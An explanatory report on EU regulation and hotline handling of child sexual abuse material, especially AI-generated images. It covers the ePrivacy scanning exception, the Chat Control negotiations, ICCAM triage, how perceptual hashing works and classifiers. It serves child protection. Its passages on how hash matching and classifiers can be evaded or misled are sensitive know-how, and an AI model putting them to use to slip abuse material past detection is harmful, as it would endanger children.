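- It must assess the effect on users' privacy and consult the data protection authority in advance, although services that were already scanning have a transition period.
- Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse, but must not be able to work out what the conversation is about.
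- The service may keep data about a suspected case for no more than 12 months.
- It must tell users that it scans, and give them a way to complain.

The exception does not cover audio communications or messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Without all three tenses, a service might claim that it could lawfully scan a message just before encryption or just after decryption.

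The exception covers both known and new material. To find known material, a service compares hashes with those in a database. To find new material, it can use software that estimates whether an image shows abuse, but a person must confirm the result before the service reports it to the police or to a hotline or similar organisation. A match with known material does not need this confirmation, although people must still oversee the system.

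AI-generated CSAM falls under the exception because the regulation uses the same two definitions from the 2011 directive as the AI Act. A newly generated image counts as new material, so a person has to check it, but that person does not have to decide whether it is synthetic. The regulation also requires message services that rely on the exception to report every "reasoned and verified suspicion", without the DSA's condition about a threat to someone's life or safety. They must therefore report such suspicions even when the image is fully synthetic.

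Services must publish their first reports on this scanning by the end of January 2027. They must count CSAM and grooming separately, but the regulation does not require a separate count of AI-generated material. It allows the Commission to subdivide the categories in the reporting form. Without such a breakdown, the reports will not show how much of the material found is AI-generated.

### The gap in 2026

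The current exception replaced one from 2021, which lawmakers had already extended once. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 2021 exception by another two years. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* reports that MEPs initially backed a shorter extension, to August 2027, by 458 votes to 103. But Parliament and the Council could not agree, and MEPs rejected the proposal on 26 March by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. The 2021 exception expired on 3 April.

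The ePrivacy exception concerns private communications, and the DSA still allowed hosts to search public content after it lapsed. The ECLAG coalition's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* was therefore too broad in warning that online services would "no longer be able to detect" CSAM on their platforms. The legal position on private messages was disputed. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* describes scanning them without the exception as legally uncertain, not explicitly prohibited, but the interim regulation's preamble states that, without a national exception, companies can no longer rely on general data protection law for this scanning. On the day the exception lapsed, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat reaffirmed their commitment to voluntary detection.

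The exception returned even though more MEPs voted to reject the law than to keep it. In July the Council sent Parliament its own version of the law. MEPs needed 360 votes to reject or amend it at that stage, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The vote was 314 for rejection and 276 against, as the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* shows. MEPs did add the exclusion of encrypted messages, which the Council accepted on 23 July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 31 July and applies until 3 April 2028.

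The Commission's report on how well the exception works, including whether it is proportionate, is due at the end of January 2028, 18 months after entry into force. The exception expires about two months later, so the report will probably come too late to help lawmakers design its replacement.

### What the 58% fall shows

Campaigners' main evidence about the harm a gap causes comes from the earlier one, which began in December 2020. NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, receives reports from technology companies through its CyberTipline. It found that EU-related reports fell by 58%. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* says NCMEC measured this over the 18 weeks after the new privacy rules took effect.

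ECPAT's *When will Facebook resume its measures* (2021) recounts that Microsoft, Google and others kept scanning under those rules, while Facebook decided that scanning had become unlawful and stopped. The fall therefore depended heavily on how one very large company read the law. The fall continued through 2021, even after the first exception took effect on 2 August, and in October ECPAT was still asking when Facebook would resume.

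The 58% figure is good evidence that reports drop sharply when a major service stops looking. It does not measure abuse or the number of victims, or predict what happened in 2026, when four large companies had publicly committed to detection. IWF updated its page after the exception returned, but the page still uses the 58% figure and gives no equivalent for the 2026 gap. The earlier gap also came before today's image generators, so the figure does not show how much AI-generated material a service would miss.

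### The proposed permanent law

The Commission proposed the Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse in May 2022. It would replace the temporary exception and add duties that the DSA lacks. Hosts and messaging services would have to assess the risk that people use them for CSAM or grooming, and take steps to reduce it. National authorities could obtain orders requiring a host to remove specific material within 24 hours. Services would have to report suspected abuse to a new EU agency.

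None of these duties depends on how someone made an image. A standalone image generator is not automatically a host or a message service, but it would become a host if it also stored customers' pictures or let them publish their results. The AI Act's rules on safeguards concern what a generator can produce, and the proposed regulation what people do with the result on other services.

Negotiators have made the most visible progress on the agency. By February they had provisionally agreed to call it the EU Centre for the Protection of Children from Child Sexual Abuse, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the interinstitutional technical meeting on 13 February 2026* (2026). The Centre would run databases of digital identifiers, such as hashes, for finding known and new material and detecting grooming. It could use only material that national authorities had already identified as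 illegal. Parliament also wanted a judge to validate that decision, but negotiators had not yet agreed on this. There is no separate database for AI-generated images, so a synthetic image confirmed as illegal could go into the same one as a photograph.

Detection is the main obstacle. The Commission originally wanted orders that could force services to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages, and so did the member states after years of argument. In June, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described the remaining choice as one between letting services scan everyone voluntarily and requiring them to scan suspects. A sixth round of political talks at the end of September left the question open, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026).

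The table compares the current exception with the two sides' positions in November. It draws on Anoni's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a privacy news site's account of a leaked German diplomatic cable, and on Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026).

| | Interim regulation | Governments in the Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
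| Whose messages | Any user's | Any user's | Those of specific users |
| Who decides | The service | The service | A judge |
| Known material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New material | Yes | Most of the positions in the cable include it | No |
| Grooming | Yes | At least nine countries want it | No |

The row on new material matters most for AI. If services could search only for known material, they could look for exact or similar copies of a generated image only after a competent body had confirmed the image and added its hash to a database. A nudified picture of a pupil shared in one school's group chat might never be added unless somebody reports it.

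The Irish government, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of the year, hoped to finish the negotiations on 8 December. Rudl reports that Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, had accepted compromises that the other political groups' negotiators would not support. The Irish government then considered bypassing these negotiators and approaching the groups' leaders, though it denied having contacted them. Reuter describes a later idea to combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil-rights group, called this ridiculous because Parliament had asked for targeted measures *instead of* mass scanning.

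National ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and Reuter thought a deal on 8 December was far from certain. If the talks fail, the negotiators still have until April 2028 under the interim regulation.

### The dispute over private messages

Privacy campaigners object that voluntary scanning searches the messages of people who are not suspected of anything. *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, calls it mass surveillance by large technology companies. Reuter quotes Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, who argues that making such surveillance voluntary for the company does not make it compatible with the rule of law. He wants a judge to approve each search, on the basis of concrete suspicion. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator in Parliament, predicts that courts would strike down any law permitting mass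 scanning.

The IWF replies that scanning is targeted because the software looks only for signs of abuse, and nobody sees a message unless the software flags it. This doesn't answer the legal objection, which is about whose messages the software examines. According to the interim regulation's preamble, even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, so the question is whether the benefit justifies the interference.

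Child-protection groups say detection technology clearly helps. ECLAG attributes 99% of the images and videos reported in recent years to platforms that use it. The groups also point out that victims have a right to privacy, which people violate every time they share a recording of the abuse. The 99% figure shows how much the reporting system relies on automated searches, but it doesn't show how many of those reports came from private messages or led police to a child. The Commission has struggled to assess the exception because companies report their results inconsistently. Lawmakers have therefore been renewing or rejecting it without better data, which could strengthen either side's case.

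**Errors.** *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter that 594 researchers from 34 countries had signed by 1 December, argues that nobody can yet build a system that detects new material or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. Even a small error rate is a serious problem when almost everything a system scans is innocent. If a service scanned a billion pictures, of which 10,000 were CSAM, and its software wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 10 million innocent pictures, or 1,000 for each illegal one. The service could set the software to flag fewer pictures, but it would then miss more abuse.

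The letter warns that these mistakes would expose innocent people's information to the authorities. Under the interim regulation, human confirmation should stop most of them before that happens, but it requires a stranger to look at the picture, which may be a family photograph or one that a teenager sent to a partner. AI-generated material makes detection harder because the software has to judge the age of figures who have no real age.

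The researchers say that the usual hashing methods for detecting known material are less precise than their makers claimed, easy to evade, and open to attacks that could produce false accusations. IWF answers that trusted organisations protect the hash lists from tampering. This is a good reply to the fear that someone might corrupt a list, but a weaker one to the researchers' concern that an attacker could make an innocent picture match a genuine entry.

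IWF's strongest argument for searching beyond known material is that AI generators can keep producing images that no database contains, so hash matching alone cannot find them when they first appear. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the Commission says that reports of newly created CSAM have increased more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI. The article gives no figure for AI's share of the increase. The increase makes it more harmful to limit searches to known material, but it doesn't make the software for finding new material any more accurate.

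**Encryption.** Excluding encrypted messages leaves a large gap. The NZ Herald reports that the number of incidents reported to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, after NCMEC adjusted for a change in reporting methods. Facebook accounted for the biggest drop. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that the most likely cause was the end-to-end encryption that Facebook began introducing in December 2023.

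Negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law too. But Reuter reports that under a leaked Irish proposal, made public on 1 December, the rules on voluntary scanning would no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The German Bar Association fears that this would allow client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks a message before it is encrypted. The 594 researchers compare this to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes. They also warn that less democratic governments could use the same software to search for political content.

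IWF favours "upload prevention", which checks a file before the sender's app encrypts it and blocks known CSAM. As IWF says, this leaves the encryption itself untouched, but the researchers object to any inspection of a private message by software that its sender doesn't control. How intrusive the check is depends partly on what happens after a match. Blocking a file without telling anyone reveals much less than reporting the sender to the police, but it also gives investigators nothing to follow up. Upload prevention would not stop a newly generated image, because it looks for known CSAM.

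## How a hotline handles a report of synthetic material

A newly generated image may come to light only when somebody sees it and reports it. Suppose a person in Dublin finds a forum page that appears to contain CSAM and thinks AI may have produced some of the pictures. They send the page's address to the Irish Internet Hotline, INHOPE's member in Ireland. The forum is hosted in the Netherlands, so hotlines and police in both countries may deal with the report before any of the material is removed.

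### Arrival and first assessment

The sender's guess about whether the material is AI-generated is weak evidence and does not change the first step. Between 24 May and 30 June 2023, when the IWF first confirmed AI-generated material online, it investigated 29 reported web addresses and could confirm seven, according to INHOPE's *IWF Confirms Identification of AI-generated CSAM*.

An analyst has to look at the reported page because many reports turn out not to involve CSAM. Hotlines confirmed only 56% of the reports they received in the first quarter of 2026 as CSAM, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Latest hotline trends* (2026). They classed more than 43,000, about one in eight, as not illegal.

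Some hotlines are not allowed to make this assessment themselves. *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (Kuo and Raidma, 2024) surveyed the law and hotline practice in INHOPE's member countries. In 41 of 49 countries, analysts could lawfully assess reported material. In the other eight, including Croatia, Italy, Slovenia and Spain, the hotline had to forward the report to the police for assessment. Hotlines in those countries therefore cannot set their own policy on AI-generated images.

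The Irish analyst applies Irish law. Kuo and Raidma list digitally generated CSAM as illegal in Ireland, with no condition about context, so the analyst does not need to know how the picture was made.

If the material looks illegal, the analyst enters the address in ICCAM, whose name stands for "I see Child Abuse Material". INHOPE's *What is ICCAM?* (2023) describes what follows. The software collects what it finds at that address, including linked pages, and the analyst puts each image or video into one of three classes:

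- **Baseline:** illegal everywhere, by INTERPOL's international criteria.
- **Nationally illegal:** illegal under the law of the analyst's country.
- **Not illegal.**

One reported forum page can therefore produce many ICCAM records.

INTERPOL downloads everything in the first two classes and adds it to its International Child Sexual Exploitation database. Investigators from more than 70 countries use the database to compare images, look for clues and avoid duplicating each other's work. It holds 4.9 million images and videos and has helped identify 42,300 victims, according to INTERPOL's *International Child Sexual Exploitation database*. INHOPE is also building a portal called CPORT to give national police forces access to ICCAM. The project began in January 2023 and was still one of INHOPE's priorities for 2026.

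If an image has already been classified in ICCAM, the system automatically applies that classification when the image is reported again, according to INHOPE's *A Deep Dive into ICCAM* (2023). This saves time and spares analysts from seeing the same abuse repeatedly, but it does not help with newly generated images.

At the launch of its 2025 report, INHOPE said that 28% of content was new and needed an analyst's review. At that rate, an analyst would view 280 of every 1,000 files. If all 1,000 were freshly generated, the analyst would have to view every one.

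Reusing classifications could also repeat errors. If the first analyst mistakes a photograph of real abuse for a synthetic image, the wrong label may be reused whenever the picture is reported again, until somebody reopens the case.

### How hotlines classify and label the material

INTERPOL's *Blocking and categorizing content* sets three conditions for baseline material. The material must show a real child who appears prepubescent, it must contain serious sexual abuse, and three independent reviewers must agree on both points. INTERPOL considers such material illegal in all 196 member countries. It distributes hashes of baseline files, which internet companies can use to find and remove copies.

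A fully synthetic image cannot be classed as baseline, however realistic or severe it is. INHOPE's *What is Baseline?* (2021) says that the child must not be "animated or rendered". In ICCAM, an analyst who knows that an image is fully synthetic can at most class it as nationally illegal. INTERPOL still receives the image, but it stays off the hash list that companies can use with the least legal doubt. Other lists can include it, such as IWF's, which covers material that is illegal in the UK. IWF added 317,101 new images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its annual report.

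Manipulated material is harder to classify. An altered record of abuse shows a real child, but the picture is partly artificial, and the published criteria do not address that combination. The original clearly belongs on the baseline list if it meets the other conditions. A cautious reviewer would probably classify the altered copy as "nationally illegal", because the baseline list is valuable only as long as nobody can dispute what is on it.

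ICCAM's three classes record a legal conclusion about an image. Under INHOPE's Universal Classification Schema, analysts instead label what the image shows, and a separate mapping links those labels to each country's law. Safe Online's *A universal language for CSAM classification*, an article by one of the project's funders, traces the schema to international work between 2017 and 2019 and reports that INHOPE is building it into ICCAM. The network also planned software that would use an analyst's labels to show immediately where an image is illegal, according to INHOPE's *The future of the Universal Classification Schema*.

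INHOPE's *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema*, from June 2025, announces refined labels and clearer definitions but does not mention a label for AI-generated material. INHOPE supplies the schema only on request. The hotlines' quarterly figures include a "computer-generated" category, so at least some analysts record whether material is computer-generated.

Descriptive labels would suit synthetic material better than the three legal classes. An analyst could label an image "suspected AI" without changing its legal class, and a colleague could correct the label later.

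### Acting without proof of origin

The Irish analyst can treat the picture as CSAM at once or wait until somebody establishes where it came from, which could take a very long time. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its experts can often recognise AI imagery only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. They lack that knowledge when the child is unfamiliar, and the image stays online while the analyst waits.

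Acting at once is the better policy wherever the law covers realistic images, as Kuo and Raidma found it did in 55 of the 61 countries they compared. Mistaking a photograph for a synthetic image is also much more serious than the reverse. It may mean that nobody searches for a real child, whereas mistaking a synthetic image for a photograph may lead police to search for a child who does not exist.

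Mistaking synthetic material for real abuse imagery uses up time that investigators could spend on a real child. Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse imagery being shared online by use of artificial intelligence* quotes INHOPE's finding that lifelike manipulated and virtual images make analysis and triage more complex for hotlines and police. A suspicion that material is AI-generated is therefore worth passing on with the report, because investigators can use it to decide which cases come first. It is not a reason to delay a removal request.

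Age is a harder problem, because a hotline cannot act on everything. Practice already differs for photographs of real people. In Poland, according to Kuo and Raidma, nobody acts on a picture of someone who looks adult without reliable information about their age. Danish analysts treat the picture as CSAM if they think the person is very likely a minor. In France, it is enough that viewers could easily take the person for a minor.

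If hotlines apply these habits to invented people, whose ages nobody can check, the same borderline image may lead to a removal request in France and no action in Poland.

### Finding the host and passing the report on

Analysts trace where an image is hosted in the same way however it was made. The Irish analysts use at least three methods to locate the material at the time of assessment, according to Irish Internet Hotline's *CSAM Assessment Process*. ICCAM also looks up the hosting company automatically. Content delivery networks often make tracing difficult, because they pass on a website's files through servers in many places and can hide where the files are stored. Analysts used to email the network's operator about each case, and INHOPE announced a lookup button for this in 2023.

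The next step depends on the country:

- If the server is in Ireland, the hotline notifies the Irish police and the hosting company.
- If it is in another country with a hotline, such as the Netherlands, ICCAM passes the report to the hotline there.
- If the country has no hotline, another member of the network takes the case.

Often the hosting country has no hotline. INHOPE traced suspected CSAM to 84 countries in 2025 but had hotlines in only 52, so at least 32 had none. IWF sends such cases to the UK's National Crime Agency, which forwards them to INTERPOL for the police in the hosting country. IWF keeps monitoring the images and contacts the host directly after an agreed period.

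The Dutch hotline then judges the forum page under Dutch law. The Netherlands hosted 36% of confirmed CSAM in 2025 and Romania 14%, so their laws matter more than most. Both countries treat digitally generated CSAM as illegal, but with conditions about context. In Romania, for example, the image must credibly depict a minor, which a lifelike picture of a young child should easily do.

The United States hosted 11%. According to IWF, federal prosecutors there can use the CSAM laws if an AI-generated image depicts a real child, but must rely on obscenity law if it is entirely synthetic. Whether the child is real can therefore affect how an American case proceeds, although the analyst who sent the report may have had no way of knowing.

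### An image that is legal where it is stored

The outcome may be different for a picture that is visibly computer-generated, shows no real child, and is on a server in Finland. Kuo and Raidma list digitally generated CSAM as illegal in Ireland but legal in Finland if it is "distinctly" digital. Lifelike images are illegal in both countries. EU law permits this difference because the 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise images of invented children only if they are realistic.

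The report would probably proceed as follows:

1. The Irish analyst classes the picture as nationally illegal, and ICCAM makes it available to INTERPOL.
2. ICCAM passes the report to the Finnish hotline, because the server is in Finland.
3. The Finnish analyst finds that the picture is legal there, so neither the hotline nor the police can order its removal as CSAM.
4. A hotline can still ask the hosting company to delete the picture voluntarily, for example because it breaks the company's own rules.

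The company may refuse, but such requests often succeed. In 2025 the Irish hotline assessed 456 reports of material that sexually exploited children but might not be illegal, and achieved an 88% removal rate, according to Echo Live's *Computer-generated child sexual abuse material rose by 325 per cent last year* (2026). Not all of those reports involved synthetic images, so the rate for cases like the Finnish one could be quite different. INHOPE wants to extend removal procedures to exploitative material that is not illegal.

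The system works much better in the opposite direction. If someone in Finland reports the same picture hosted on an Irish server, the Finnish hotline can pass the report on through ICCAM, even though the picture is legal in Finland, and the Irish hotline can then have it removed. Better Internet for Kids singles out this kind of exchange as a major benefit of the system.

International treaties may gradually reduce these differences. In June 2026, two Council of Europe committees that oversee treaties on cybercrime and child protection declared that the treaties already cover AI-generated material, even if it depicts no real child. INHOPE's *Council of EU Committees Affirm* (2026) welcomed the statement, though its title mistakes the Council of Europe for an EU body.

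The committees also urged countries to review any reservations (opt-outs from part of a treaty) that limit prosecutions. But analysts have to apply national law, so the statement will not change a hotline's decisions until governments act on it. The statement also refers to "simulated or realistic representations", so people could disagree about whether it covers a picture that is obviously artificial.

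### Notice, removal and checking

In the original case, the Dutch hotline finds the page illegal, and the police and the hosting company have to be told. Who contacts the company varies by country. Kuo and Raidma found that hotlines could send removal notices themselves in 27 countries and that the police sent them in 22. A notice's legal force depends on the Digital Services Act and national law.

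When the material is on a large platform, a hotline with trusted flagger status can use a priority channel. Fourteen INHOPE members had that status in the first quarter of 2026, and ten of them sent more than 15,500 notices. The Greek hotline SafeLine sent 180% more reports to platforms in 2025 after it gained the status, according to INHOPE's *SafeLine 2025 Annual Report*.

INHOPE gives these times for 2025:

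| | Within a day | Two to seven days | More than seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police receive the report | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| Content disappears | 10% | 21% | 69% |

Hosting companies received 76% of web addresses on the same day, slightly more than in 2024. Reports to police became much slower than in 2024, when police received 72% within a day and only 4% took more than a week. INHOPE thinks the delays are linked to the large number of forums and to uncooperative hosting locations.

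These figures are hard to reconcile with the one INHOPE quotes most often. *Opening from the Executive Director* (Woolfe, 2026) gives an average removal time of 1.4 days in countries with a hotline and 41 days elsewhere. If the average in hotline countries were 1.4 days, at most a fifth of removals there could have taken over a week. For 69% of all removals to have taken that long, at least 60% of removals would have to come from countries without a hotline. Yet six countries with hotlines (the Netherlands, Romania, the United States, Luxembourg, Bulgaria and France) hosted 75% of confirmed CSAM.

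The two sets of figures probably cover different records or measure from different points. INHOPE's *Notice & Takedown* measures from when a hotline receives a report, whereas the Irish hotline, which says most CSAM in Ireland is removed within 24 hours, measures from when the company receives the notice. INHOPE also warns that analysts log the times by hand, as a low priority, so actual responses may be faster. A local hotline very likely speeds up removal, but the claim that it cuts the time from 41 days to 1.4 needs better evidence.

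Most reported material is eventually removed. The Irish hotline's annual report for 2025 gives a removal rate of 99.6% for CSAM. According to heise online's *Illegal content on the internet*, the German hotline eco achieved a rate of 98.58% worldwide for all the illegal content it handled and 100% for content in Germany, but removals took considerably longer than before.

Someone still has to check that the page has been removed and does not return. INHOPE reports that site operators increasingly move their collections to new hosts in other countries immediately after a removal. ICCAM can recognise the old images when they reappear, but an analyst has to assess any newly generated images the operator has added from the beginning.

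### Practice in Ireland, the UK and Nigeria

The Nigerian entries below come from INHOPE's *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (2024), the full version of Kuo and Raidma's summary.

| | Ireland | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally generated CSAM | Illegal | Illegal, however realistic it is | Illegal, but no law specifically on AI |
| Material on a server in the country | Hotline immediately notifies police and the hosting company | Hotline asks police about ongoing investigations and sends the company a notice | Hotline notifies police |
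| Usual removal time in the country | Within 24 hours of the notice | Often within hours | Not given |

The British hotline's check with police protects investigations, and it hardly slows the network down because less than 1% of the criminal content the IWF finds is in the UK. Both the Irish and British hotlines can ask for a synthetic image to be removed without proving its origin.

In Nigeria the outcome depends more on the police. For several types of material, hosting companies have no obligations until police contact them, and drawings are illegal only if a prosecutor can make a convincing case. An image between a drawing and a photograph could therefore stay online longer there, especially if police prioritize cases with an identifiable victim.

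### When children report images of themselves

A child who reports their own image can answer the questions analysts usually find hardest. Analysts at the UK's Report Remove service know that the picture concerns a real person under 18, so they do not have to guess the person's age or find out whether the face belongs to anybody. The child can also tell them that the picture is fake. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) mentions the victim's own account as one basis on which IWF labels material as AI-generated.

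If the image meets the legal threshold for CSAM, the IWF can create a hash of it and share the hash with internet companies, which can then block copies. This works equally well for nudified and genuine photographs, so the child does not need to prove that AI was involved. It can also work before anyone has posted the image publicly, when there is no web address to include in an ordinary report.

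Take It Down, a service run by NCMEC in the United States, doesn't use an analyst at this stage. It creates the hash on the child's phone or computer, so the picture never leaves the device. A frightened teenager may find that easier, but nobody checks whether the image is illegal before its hash reaches the participating companies.

These services also reach boys, who rarely appear in the hotlines' other figures. Girls appear in 98% of the CSAM that INHOPE's members record. But boys made 95% of the sexual extortion reports to Report Remove in 2026, and the number had already passed the total for 2025, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026). INHOPE suspects that its figures understate the abuse of boys, partly because of stigma.

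### Reports about a tool or app

People may also report an app that offers to make sexual images of children when the reported page shows no such images. ICCAM classifies only images and videos, so it can't process that report. The analyst can first check whether the service displays or links to any CSAM. For example, IWF has found AI-generated abuse images on chatbot services, and a hotline can handle those images as usual even if it has no power over the chatbot.

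Analysts should not test the app to see what it produces. A hotline's legal permission normally covers material that other people made, and generating a new image could be a crime.

A hotline can safely record the app's address, its provider, the hosting company and the wording of its advertisements, which can be evidence of the app's intended purpose. It can send this record to the police and to the authority that enforces the AI Act, which also takes complaints from the public. The hotline can alert an app store or search engine as well.

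Someone may also report a model file. IWF analysts have seen people circulate models trained on images of known victims. Such a file contains no picture to classify, so in most countries the hotline can do little except inform the police.

The AI Act changes hotline work most when a report concerns an image generator. Before 2 December 2026, a report about a poorly protected generator often had no obvious recipient in the EU, because the provider might not have committed any crime. Authorities now have a prohibition to enforce. A hotline's message to a provider also has legal significance, because providers must correct misuse that others report. Often, though, a hotline will not know which service produced an image and can contact only the company that hosts the image.

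The rest of the procedure is the same as it was on 1 December. National criminal law determines whether a picture is CSAM and whether an analyst may view it. ICCAM sends reports to the hosting country, and the hosting company's duties come from the Digital Services Act.

### Workload and welfare

If 28% of all the records in ICCAM in 2025 were new, the network's 220 or so analysts had roughly 1.3 million images and videos to review, an average of about 6,000 each. Most analysts' workloads probably differed from that average, because Bulgaria processed most of the records.

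It is also unclear how fast the workload is growing. INHOPE's latest report gives 1.06 million records for 2024, but its *Annual Report 2024* gives nearly 2.5 million media files. The volume in 2025 was more than four times the first figure but only about twice the second. The two figures may measure different things.

IWF's team has 17 analysts, who search for material and respond to reports, and 11 assessors, who grade images and videos, according to its *Hotline assessment overview*. IWF assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 69% of them. If the 11 assessors had graded all the files that IWF added to its hash list that year, each would have graded nearly 29,000, or around 125 per working day.

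AI-generated files are still a small part of this workload, but on average they probably take more effort than photographs. They are more likely to be new, and the analyst may have to consider their origin as well as their content. Videos are especially demanding, because most AI-generated videos the IWF found in 2025 were in the most severe category. Neither INHOPE's annual report nor its account of the launch measures the extra time.

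They do not measure the effect on analysts' welfare either. INHOPE added a training module on wellbeing in 2025, and 59 analysts completed its core training that year. Some analysts might find an abuse image less distressing if they knew that no child had been harmed, but they usually cannot be sure of that when they first see a realistic image.

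## Telling synthetic material from photographs of real abuse

A hotline can ask a company to remove a realistic image without knowing how it was made, but police have more reason to find out. A photograph of abuse records a crime against a child who may still be in danger, and its details may help investigators find that child. A fully synthetic image can contain details that look just as promising but don't help investigators find any child.

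Checking whether the child in an image is real takes time. The paper *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) argues that this work delays the response to children in ongoing abuse and strains forensic units. It adds that reports to clearing houses such as NCMEC do not always state whether AI was involved.

### What investigators need to know

"Is this AI?" is only one of the questions that matter to an investigator, and often not the most important one.

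| | Did AI produce or alter it? | Does it show a real child? | Does it record real abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of abuse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered record of abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, in part |
| Nudified ordinary photograph | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fully synthetic image | Yes | Perhaps a likeness | No |

Software that detected AI use perfectly would still group an altered photograph of real abuse with a picture of a child who never existed. If police gave the whole group low priority, they would neglect a real victim.

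Alteration can also make that victim harder to find. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that alteration may erase or obscure the details investigators use to identify and locate a child.

Identifying children in CSAM can be hard even when police have the suspect's equipment. In Pauillac, a small town in south-west France, a local photographer has been under formal investigation since November 2025 for possessing and distributing CSAM, some of it AI-generated. Prosecutors reported at least several thousand files. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Small Towns Across France, Victims Face an Uphill Battle for Justice*, investigators could not accurately identify the children, so the gendarmerie asked families to send in their own photographs and say where, and at what age, the suspect might have photographed their children. Hotline analysts usually have far less information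 than these investigators had.

Even the last row of the table is not entirely clear-cut, because a generated face can resemble a real one from the training data. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that used a similarity score to match synthetic faces with real ones. The study found matches in every dataset it examined, but for some pairs, not every human reviewer saw a resemblance. A high score can therefore give an investigator a lead, but it doesn't prove that the image depicts a particular child.

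Police also cannot safely ignore a case just because its images are synthetic. In Normandy in 2025, a 20-year-old man used AI to turn photographs of 13 teenage girls into sexual images. AlgorithmWatch reports that investigators who searched his computer equipment also found recordings of real abuse.

### Recognising files that somebody has already seen

The easiest way to avoid judging an image twice is to recognise it, and hashes do this in two ways.

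An exact, or cryptographic, hash identifies one particular file. Two identical files always have the same hash, and two different files almost never do. Changing a single pixel produces a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. Exact matching therefore produces almost no false matches but misses any copy that differs from the original.

A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. For example, a program might divide a photograph of a lighthouse into 16 squares and produce a 16-bit hash by writing 1 for each square that is brighter than the picture's average and 0 for each of the others. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions at which their hashes differ, a number called the Hamming distance.

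| Picture | Hash | Distance from the listed hash |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse photograph on the list | 1110 1100 0100 0010 | 0 |
| Smaller copy of the same photograph | 1110 1100 0110 0010 | 1 |
| Newly generated picture of a lighthouse | 1010 1001 0110 1011 | 6 |
| Photograph of a bicycle | 0010 0111 1101 1000 | 9 |

If a distance of 3 or less counts as a match, the program accepts the smaller copy and rejects the other two pictures. The generated lighthouse does not match, even though it shows the same kind of thing, because the hash records the pattern of light and dark, not the subject.

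With a threshold of 3, 697 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit hashes would match the listed one, so a random hash would match about 1% of the time. A threshold of 1 would cut that to about one in 3,900, but the program would miss copies whose hashes differ by 2 or 3 bits. Real perceptual hashes are much longer, which makes accidental matches far rarer.

*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) tested PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released, and found near-perfect results for resized and converted pictures. Even in the worst of these results, the distance between hashes was only a fifteenth of the maximum allowed for a match. PDQ performed much worse after some heavier changes.

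According to *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), companies set strict thresholds to avoid flagging innocent images. The paper accepts that perceptual hashes are widely vulnerable to deliberate attack, which critics of message scanning also stress, but it reports no known real attack in more than a decade of use. The lack of known attacks is more reassuring about false accusations than about missed files, since a file that slips through may go unnoticed.

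Neither type of hash can recognise a newly generated image until somebody has confirmed it and added its hash to a list. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing child-exploitation cases, calls this a fundamental limit of the method. Hash matching still helps against the circulation of synthetic images already on a list. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, is extending the method to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

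A match can also help establish an image's origin. If an altered image is still close enough to the original for a perceptual match, it can lead an investigator to the earlier record and perhaps to a child whom police have already identified. The lack of a match doesn't indicate whether an image is real or synthetic, because new images of either kind won't be in the database yet.

### Classifiers for material nobody has seen

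A classifier is software that learns from labelled examples and estimates which category a new file belongs to. One kind estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, and another estimates whether an AI system produced it.

Classifiers can detect abuse material that hash matching misses. Thorn, a non-profit technology organisation, develops them for online platforms. They can also save time in an investigation. If police seize a device with 100,000 unfamiliar files, a classifier can sort them so that officers first see those most likely to show abuse. A high score does not show that the child is real, though, because a synthetic image that looks like a photograph should also score highly. People still have to confirm the result.

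Classifiers try to detect AI-generated images directly, typically by looking for statistical traces that generators leave behind. Their main weakness is that generators keep changing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) cites research in which regular retraining helped a detector with new generators, but major changes in how the generators worked still reduced its accuracy.

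It is difficult to say how well either kind works on CSAM. Few people may lawfully possess the material needed for a test, so outside researchers cannot easily check a developer's figures. Developers could publish more about their error rates, including a breakdown by type of material, without releasing any images.

### How well people and software do

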